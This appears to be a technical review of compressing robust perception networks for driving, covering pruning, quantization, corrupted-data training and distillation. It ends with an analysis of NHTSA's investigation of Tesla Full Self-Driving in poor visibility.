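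1. The software makes corrupted copies of each image. Three parallel branches each apply four changes, drawn at random from a list of eight that includes colour shifts, Gaussian blur and spatter. The software then combines the three results with the original, much as AugMix does.
2. It simulates 8-bit rounding of the weights, as in other quantization-aware training.
3. The network processes the clean image and its corrupted copies, and the software computes the loss and updates the weights.
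4. In every epoch, the software removes a few more of the smallest weights until it reaches the target.

The loss is

J = J_CE + λ · J_JSD,

where J_CE is the ordinary segmentation loss on the clean image and J_JSD is the AugMix consistency loss between the clean and corrupted versions. The labels therefore guide only the predictions on clean images. In the runs for which Varghese and colleagues state λ, it is one millionth, which looks negligible. But J_JSD, as they define it, adds up the disagreement over all pixels, while J_CE is an average. With training crops of 513 by 513 pixels, the disagreement per pixel has an effective weight of about 0.26.

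The test corruptions were three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur. The training list contains no noise, so any gain on noise carried over from other changes. The blur test is easier, since the network trained on Gaussian blur. Nobody tested these networks in fog, rain or snow.

Varghese and colleagues define severity by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1, and each severity level lowers the score by 0.1. This puts noise and blur on a common scale, which most benchmarks lack.

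### What the compression ratios mean

HCRC's compression ratio is the share of prunable weights that the method removes, but the model's total size falls by much more. At a ratio of 30 percent, the model shrank from 237 megabytes to 52 (a 78 percent reduction), and at 50 percent it shrank to 47 (80 percent).

Most of the memory saving comes from storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which alone would cut 237 megabytes to 59. Pruning 30 percent saved only another 7 megabytes, and pruning 50 percent instead saved 12. These sizes are consistent with a network in which only about 40 percent of the weights could be pruned.

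Model size is also the only memory figure in the chapter, so the effect on peak memory is unknown. Quantization cut the processing time on a server processor from 5.2 to 2.7 seconds per image. Varghese and colleagues don't report how much more time pruning saved.

### Does the joint run beat the sequence?

The table shows mIoU on clean images and its mean over corrupted ones (mPC), in percent. "Robust training" means training with the augmented images and the consistency loss.

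| Version | Model size | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, corrupted | Sim KI-A, clean | Sim KI-A, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, ordinary training | 237 MB | 69.8 | 44.0 | 77.6 | 54.4 |
| Full size, robust training | 237 MB | 70.0 | 53.7 | 77.1 | 67.4 |
| 30% pruned, no robust training | 52 MB | 62.6 | 35.8 | 74.2 | 49.8 |
| 30%, robust training first | 52 MB | 64.3 | 37.1 | 72.4 | 51.6 |
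| 30%, robust training after pruning | 52 MB | 64.8 | 43.4 | 73.9 | 58.7 |
| 30%, HCRC | 52 MB | 68.1 | 52.5 | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| 50% pruned, no robust training | 47 MB | 64.5 | 37.5 | 75.7 | 47.6 |
| 50%, robust training first | 47 MB | 66.1 | 36.5 | 75.1 | 47.8 |
| 50%, robust training after pruning | 47 MB | 66.0 | 48.5 | 74.4 | 58.3 |
| 50%, HCRC | 47 MB | 66.2 | 52.0 | 76.1 | 62.0 |

HCRC scored highest among the compressed networks on both datasets. The chapter's abstract reports mPC gains of 8.39 points on Cityscapes and 2.93 on Sim KI-A. The table shows gains of 8.5 or 7.9 points on Cityscapes, depending on the ratio, and 9.4 or 7.6 on Sim KI-A. The chapter doesn't explain the mismatch, but the table is the better source because it lists the underlying scores.

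These gains are all relative to a full-size network without robust training. Measuring the effect of compression alone requires a full-size network with the same training. Varghese and colleagues trained one with corruptions of severity 2, the level they also used for HCRC when comparing pruning methods. It scored 69.5 on clean Cityscapes images and 56.1 on corrupted ones. Robust training therefore raised the score on corrupted images by about 12 points, and compression then lowered it by 3.6 points at the lower ratio and 4.2 at the higher one.

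Robust training before compression made almost no difference, leaving the pruned networks within 2 points of those with no robust training. After pruning, the networks were fine-tuned on clean images with the ordinary loss, which probably undid what they had learned about corruption. Engineers who prune a robust network should therefore keep using corrupted images during fine-tuning.

HCRC's lead over robust training after pruning is harder to interpret, because the two versions differ in more than the order of the steps. HCRC pruned gradually and trained with rounding errors. The sequential version pruned all at once and converted the finished network to 8 bits. Varghese and colleagues measured both of these differences separately:

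- Without pruning, conversion after training lowered DeepLabv3+ from 69.8 to 64.4 on clean images and from 44.0 to 41.3 on corrupted ones. Training with the rounding errors gave 68.0 and 44.0.
- When HCRC pruned all at once, its corrupted score fell from 52.5 to 50.8 at 30 percent and from 52.0 to 49.5 at 50 percent.

At 50 percent, the all-at-once version of HCRC led the sequential network by 0.9 points on corrupted images. The better quantization method alone added 2.8 points in the unpruned network, so it could explain this whole lead. At 30 percent the lead was 7.4 points, which is too large for the quantization method alone to explain.

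However, the sequential network scored 5 points higher on corrupted Cityscapes images with half of its prunable weights removed than with 30 percent removed. More pruning is unlikely to help that much, so chance differences between training runs may amount to several points. The chapter reports no repeated runs. A fairer test would give the sequential network the same gradual pruning and quantization-aware training, and repeat each version several times.

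### Corrupted scans for a smaller LiDAR detector

Han and colleagues use neither pruning nor quantization in their own method. They build a narrower LiDAR detector and train it from scratch on clean and corrupted scans, ordered by how strongly the corruption affects detection:

1. The software makes one corrupted copy of every training scan. It removes points, adds points, shifts their positions, scatters clutter in the background, or simulates rain or snow, always at severity 4 of 5.
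2. Seven pre-trained detectors process both versions, and the software merges their boxes into one list for each.
3. It matches boxes of the same class between the two lists if they overlap enough when viewed from above (an IoU of at least 0.5), and computes a sensitivity score for the pair of scans.
4. The new detector trains on all the scans, from the lowest score to the highest, in the same order in every epoch.

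The score is

u = Δ_score + Δ_box + 0.5 · Δ_miss,

where Δ_score is the mean change in confidence over the matched boxes, Δ_box is 1 minus their mean overlap, and Δ_miss is the share of boxes without a match. Suppose the detectors find four cars in the clean scan and three of them in the corrupted one. If the confidence changes by 0.1 on average and the mean overlap is 0.8, then u is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.425.

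If corruption removes every detection, no matched boxes remain, so the first two terms of the score are zero and u is only 0.5. A scan in which all the cars are still detected but poorly located can score higher, so the hardest scans don't always come last.

Han and colleagues narrowed PointRCNN's layers and also limited how many neighbours the detector gathers around each point. Where a neighbourhood holds R times as many points as the original detector used, the new detector divides the number used by about √R, within fixed limits. For example, if a neighbourhood holds 64 points on average and the original detector used 16, R is 4 and the new detector uses 8. Crowded neighbourhoods lose the most because the researchers considered their points largely redundant.

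### Where the gain and the loss come from

On KITTI cars, the small PointRCNN scored 64.4 under corruption, compared with 61.0 for the original. This looks like a gain in robustness from a smaller network, but the original detector had never trained on the corrupted scans. Han and colleagues' other experiments make it possible to separate the causes. These are AP scores at moderate difficulty:

| PointRCNN | Training scans | Order | Clean | Corrupted |
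|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size (original) | Clean | – | 80.7 | 61.0 |
| Full size | Clean and corrupted | Random | 79.6 | 64.9 |
| Full size | Clean and corrupted | By sensitivity | 82.1 | 67.1 |
| Small | Clean and corrupted | Not by sensitivity | 77.2 | 63.2 |
| Small | Clean and corrupted | By sensitivity | 80.0 | 64.4 |

Training on corrupted scans raised the score under corruption by 3.8 points, and using the sensitivity order raised it by another 2.3. Making the detector smaller then lowered the score by 2.8 points on corrupted scans and 2.1 on clean ones. Under corruption, the small detector kept 80.4 percent of its clean score and the full-size one kept 81.7 percent, so the small detector's main weakness was slightly lower accuracy on both clean and corrupted scans.

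The order may help because it places the two versions of each scan, which have the same score, next to each other. The detector may benefit from processing them together, whatever comes before or after. Han and colleagues instead argue that detectors learn better from easy scans first. Training on the same pairs in random order would test the first explanation, which is simpler.

The sensitivity order mattered more for small objects. Without it, the small detector's score on corrupted data fell from 46.3 to 39.2 for pedestrians and from 52.8 to 50.0 for cyclists. The ensemble of seven detectors also seems necessary, because without it the pedestrian score was 37.4, lower than the 39.2 without any sensitivity order.

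The reduction saved less memory in the voxel-based detector SECOND. On KITTI cars, the small version scored 67.1 under corruption with 226 megabytes of peak memory, while the full-size version, trained on the same mixture, scored 67.8 with 292 megabytes. The small SECOND took 12 milliseconds per scan, compared with 38 for the small PointRCNN. For cars, SECOND is the better choice for an engineer who can spare the 38 megabytes it uses beyond the small PointRCNN.

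Across two datasets, both designs and three object classes, scores on corrupted scans rose in 11 of 12 cases compared with the original detectors, by 4.0 points on average. Some scores on clean scans fell, including SECOND's for pedestrians on KITTI, which dropped from 51.2 to 45.0 and rose by only 0.8 on corrupted scans. On ONCE, a larger driving dataset, the small PointRCNN gained 15 points for cars within 30 metres but nothing beyond 50 metres, where a scan contains few lidar points.

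### Measured memory

Han and colleagues also measured peak memory for several pruning methods, which few studies of robustness do. These are the results for PointRCNN on clean KITTI scans, with AP for cars:

| Version | Peak memory | Time per scan | Clean AP | Corrupted AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 408 MB | 48.0 ms | 80.7 | 61.0 |
| Single weights removed by size | 440 MB | 47.0 ms | 62.8 | 49.2 |
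| Single weights removed in rounds, with rewinding | 440 MB | 47.5 ms | 77.9 | 62.3 |
| Network slimming (channels removed) | 331 MB | 45.6 ms | 77.8 | 56.8 |
| Small detector, sensitivity order | 188 MB | 38.5 ms | 80.0 | 64.4 |

Removing individual weights increased peak memory by 32 megabytes. The paper doesn't explain why, but common pruning software keeps the original weights and the mask in memory alongside the pruned weights. PointRCNN has roughly 4 million weights, which take up 16 megabytes in FP32, so the original weights and a mask of the same size would add 32 megabytes. An engineer could delete both before putting the network into a car, but the zeros would still take up as much memory as other weights unless the network used a sparse format.

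Even perfect sparse storage would barely reduce peak memory here, because the weights make up only about 4 percent of it in the original detector. The small detector saved 220 megabytes, far more than the weights occupy, so nearly all of the saving came from smaller intermediate results.

The accuracy of the pruned versions is not a fair measure of pruning, because Han and colleagues didn't compare the methods at the same memory budget. The first pruned version's poor score on clean data also suggests that it needed more retraining or less pruning.

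The robustness results are also narrow. Training and testing used the same six simulated corruptions at the same severity, and fog was not among them. Each detector has a single score for the whole mixture, so a gain on added clutter could hide a loss in snow. The paper states that its accuracy results are averages over several runs, but it describes the comparison of training orders as one run and leaves tests with several random seeds to future work.

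The speed and memory figures come from a desktop graphics card, and the memory figures include only what PyTorch itself allocated. On ONCE, the small PointRCNN still took 500 milliseconds per scan on that card, which is too slow for a LiDAR that completes ten scans a second.

### Distilling robustness into a small network

Distillation can combine robustness and small size in another way. A large teacher processes the clear image x, while a small student processes a foggy copy x̃ and learns from both the labels and the teacher:

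L = L_task(student(x̃), y) + α · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x̃)),

where α sets the teacher's influence. The teacher doesn't even have to be robust, because it never processes the fog. It also stays on the server, so the car has to hold only the student.

Studies of distillation for bad weather often don't make the student smaller than the teacher. *RoSe* (2025) trains a network that estimates distances from two cameras. Its teacher labels clear images and its student learns from clear and bad-weather versions of them, but the two have the same architecture, so the procedure saves no memory. *Always Clear Depth* (2025) notes that a student has difficulty fully matching its teacher's ability if it learns only from the teacher's distance estimates, so it uses several teachers. Matching the teacher would probably be even harder for a much smaller student.

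Studies of embedded networks use distillation mainly to recover accuracy lost in compression. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* (2026) removes 40 percent of a driving network's channels, fine-tunes it for 15 epochs and converts it to INT8. A final round of training then distills from a larger teacher with a ResNet-101 backbone. The method picks which channels to remove by the size of their weights and does not take robustness into account.

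The most useful recent figures for small networks come from traffic signs and deliberate attacks, not from weather. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, transfer knowledge from language into ordinary image classifiers. A vision-language model first describes each kind of sign in words, for example as a red sign with a white bar. A fixed text encoder turns the descriptions and the names of the signs into vectors. The classifier then trains with the loss

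L = L_CE + λ · L_align + μ · L_proto.

L_CE is the ordinary loss. L_align pulls an image's features towards the description of its sign and away from the descriptions of other signs. L_proto gives the classifier softer targets based on the signs' names, so a 50 km/h sign counts as more similar to a 60 km/h sign than to a "no entry" sign. After training, only the ordinary classifier remains.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained networks on clean images and tested them on images with artificial shadows, patches of light and printed stickers. The table shows accuracy in percent on GTSRB, a German dataset with 43 kinds of signs. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and the transformer ViT-B/16 has about 86 million.

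| Network | Training | Clean | Shadow | Light | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 96.0 | 61.4 | 75.8 | 50.4 |
| ResNet-18 | With language | 99.99 | 73.9 | 79.4 | 54.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 99.0 | 68.1 | 71.1 | 58.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | With language | 99.99 | 76.3 | 75.4 | 60.8 |

The small network trained with language did better against shadows and light than the large network with ordinary training, and its weights took up about an eighth of the memory. It still did worse than the large network against stickers. Part of its gain may come from better training in general, since its accuracy on clean signs also rose by 4 points. But on LISA, an American dataset, its clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

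These attacks are closer to natural disturbances than most, since shadows also fall on real signs. MohajerAnsari and colleagues generated the attack images against two other networks and reused them for every test, so the shadows and lights were not tailored to the classifiers in the table. But a traffic sign that fills the image is much easier to recognize than a pedestrian in fog, and the method needs a description of every class in advance. Training a small street-scene network with the same losses and testing it on ACDC would show whether language also helps in real weather.

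## Evidence from vehicles on the road

Crash investigations can show whether missing a car led to a crash, which test scores can't show because the outcome also depends on the vehicle's speed and on whether a driver steps in. But investigations cover few cases, and nobody can repeat a crash with a different network. One current investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes but needs a driver's supervision. FSD perceives the road with cameras alone, so it has no radar to fall back on when fog or glare spoils the images.

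### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires carmakers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance. It opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after four such reports involving Teslas. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had entered an area where something such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility, with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system engaged. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

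On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says this is often the final step before a recall. The document opening the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, about 800,000 more than in 2024, because it includes newer model years. It reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that may be related.

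The investigation now focuses on what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software meant to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and to warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

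The perception network and the warning system therefore failed together. Suppose that in dense fog the network misses a car in 10 percent of cases and the warning system misses the fog in 10 percent. The two failures would coincide in 1 percent of cases if they were independent, but could coincide in up to 10 percent if the same images cause both. In FSD, both systems depend on the same cameras, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent.

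Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

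One of the 24 requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but doesn't describe its contents. The title alone doesn't establish that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

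Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and the driver alerts. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing. No recall or closing document appears to have followed by 4 December 2026.

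Some of the evidence may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold material from a presentation on a new way of processing camera data. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that another of Tesla's responses has no public version at all.

### How early a warning has to come

The July letter asks Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view after it first comes into sight, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. NHTSA also wants the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and glare. These times and distances matter because a car needs a distance of

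D = v·t + v² / (2a)

to stop, where v is its speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. The table assumes a reaction time of 2 seconds, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and a stationary car that becomes visible 50 metres ahead, about the visibility in the densest FogDrive setting. The alert sounds at the moment the car becomes visible, and FSD doesn't brake.

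| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time to cover 50 metres | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 44 m | 3.6 s | No impact |
| 80 km/h | 86 m | 2.3 s | 74 km/h |
| 110 km/h | 139 m | 1.6 s | 110 km/h |

At 110 km/h the driver hits the stationary car before touching the brake. A driver looking at a phone would need more than 2 seconds to react, and any software delay leaves less time to do so.

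The software therefore has to respond to the fog before any obstacle appears. It has to estimate from the images how far ahead the network can still detect another car, and slow down enough to stop within that distance. With 50 metres of visibility and the same assumptions, the maximum safe speed is 55 km/h. The software also has to alert the driver and keep steering and braking until the driver has taken over.

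Fog that thickens gradually leaves some time to detect the problem and issue an alert. A low sun at the top of a hill can saturate a camera almost at once, so even perfect detection of the glare comes too late for an alert to help. The car then needs another sensor, or must already have slowed down.

The network's confidence in its detections is a poor basis for the estimate, because a missed object has no confidence score. A warning system needs other evidence, such as contrast, saturated areas of the image, or vehicles that disappear from one frame to the next.

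A more sensitive system also raises more false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving, and the software detects 95 of those minutes but raises an alarm in 2 percent of the clear ones. Then 198 of its 293 alarms, about two thirds, are false. Drivers may learn to ignore such a system, and if it brakes on false alarms, the car risks being hit from behind. NHTSA asks Tesla for its counts of correct and false detections, and for any trade-offs it observed when trying to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

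In 2024 Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" alert less prominent by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. Frequent false alarms could be one reason for the change, but a driver who is looking away from the screen won't notice a silent alert.

The case provides less evidence about rain and darkness, the conditions in which the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost the most performance. This is because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as a condition the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness.

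### Tesla's position

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to a Newsday article on a separate FSD investigation. This argument has some force in fog, because drivers can see the fog themselves and slow down without an alert.

But a driver can't see which objects the software has missed. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks whether Tesla's public statements match what the system can do. Its examples include a post by Tesla saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". The dispute is partly about whether a warning in the manual is enough when Tesla's advertising suggests that the system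 works in bad weather.

Tesla has publicly claimed that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to the document that closed the preliminary phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The name suggests that the network works with the camera sensor's raw readings, which could help where ordinary image processing discards detail in very bright or dark areas. The method can't recover detail from pixels that have already reached their maximum reading, and the claim as NHTSA reports it doesn't extend to fog or dust. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for test results and a list of the hardware that can use the method.

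In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla attributes a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions to a new image encoder trained on millions of internet videos. This fits the evidence that varied pre-training improves robustness, but Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* reports that Tesla hasn't explained how it calculated the figure. The notes give no separate result for fog or glare. Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather, but also less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving modes, where a late alert leaves the driver the least time to react.

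### Why nine crashes don't give a crash rate

The nine crashes show that these failures happen on public roads. To find out how often they happen, NHTSA would need the distance that cars drove with FSD in poor visibility:

rate = crashes with FSD in poor visibility / distance driven with FSD in poor visibility.

The number of vehicles doesn't show how far they have driven on FSD in poor visibility. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) quotes Musk as saying in December that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, so many of the 3.2 million cars probably don't use it regularly. Total FSD mileage would also mislead, because if 1 percent of it is in poor visibility, dividing by the total understates the rate in poor visibility a hundredfold.

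The data requested in the July letter won't fully fill this gap. It includes monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, and it starts in July 2024, after the fatal crash in November 2023. A comparison with human drivers would also need their crashes and mileage in similar fog.

The count is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. However, under the July letter's definition, a crash counts if FSD was active at any time from 15 seconds before it began, so the count can include crashes in which the driver had already taken over. Even a complete count of nine independent crashes would be statistically compatible with a true average of about 4 to 17.

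### Driverless services in bad weather

A driverless taxi can't hand over to a driver, so it has to stop safely if it is outside its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which it is designed to work. The operator has to define this domain and can also pause the whole service before a storm. Sensor cleaning widens the range of usable weather somewhat by removing dirt and drops from the lens, but it doesn't help with fog.

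Safety records are harder to interpret when operators limit the weather in which their vehicles drive. Suppose a fleet has 1 crash per million kilometres in normal weather and 5 per million in heavy snow, and 4 percent of its driving is in heavy snow, which gives an overall rate of 1.16. If the operator stops the service whenever it snows heavily, the rate falls to 1.00 although the perception network is the same. Pausing is the right decision for the passengers, but the lower rate does not show that the network can cope with snow. To support a claim of good performance in snow, an operator would have to publish how far its vehicles drove in snow.

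NHTSA has also asked Tesla about the safety of its robotaxis in Texas in poor weather. According to Shepardson at Reuters, Tesla declared all of its answers confidential business information, and NHTSA says federal law restricts their release. The answers matter for private cars too, because Tesla planned to give customers its robotaxi software with version 15, according to Teslarati.

### Older computers and smaller networks

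Tesla's fleet also shows how the memory in a car's computer can limit the networks it runs. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that the older AI3 computer (also called Hardware 3) has about one eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4. Tesla had expected a threefold difference, and he blamed a fault in a part of the chip design that came from another company. According to Teslarati, Musk had admitted in April that the older computer would never run Full Self-Driving without supervision.

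Given the eightfold difference, if a network whose speed depends on moving data took 25 milliseconds per frame on AI4, it would take 200 on AI3. At 110 km/h, the car would travel 6 metres between results on AI3, compared with less than 1 metre on AI4. To match AI4's speed, AI3 would have to move one eighth as much data per frame. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the data. The remaining fourfold reduction would have to come from a smaller network, smaller images or fewer stored frames, any of which could reduce accuracy in fog.

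Musk's figures don't compare safety, and they don't show that memory played a part in any of the nine crashes. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the hardware version of every car and the identification number of every car that crashed. This would let it count the crashes for each computer but not calculate crash rates, because the mileage it requested isn't broken down by hardware version.

Even with that mileage, it may be hard to isolate the effect of the network, because cars with different computers may differ in their cameras, their age and how their owners drive. Tesla could isolate it by running the AI3 and AI4 versions on the same foggy recordings, at the resolution and frame rate each computer can handle. It could then compare how far away each version first detects the vehicle ahead.
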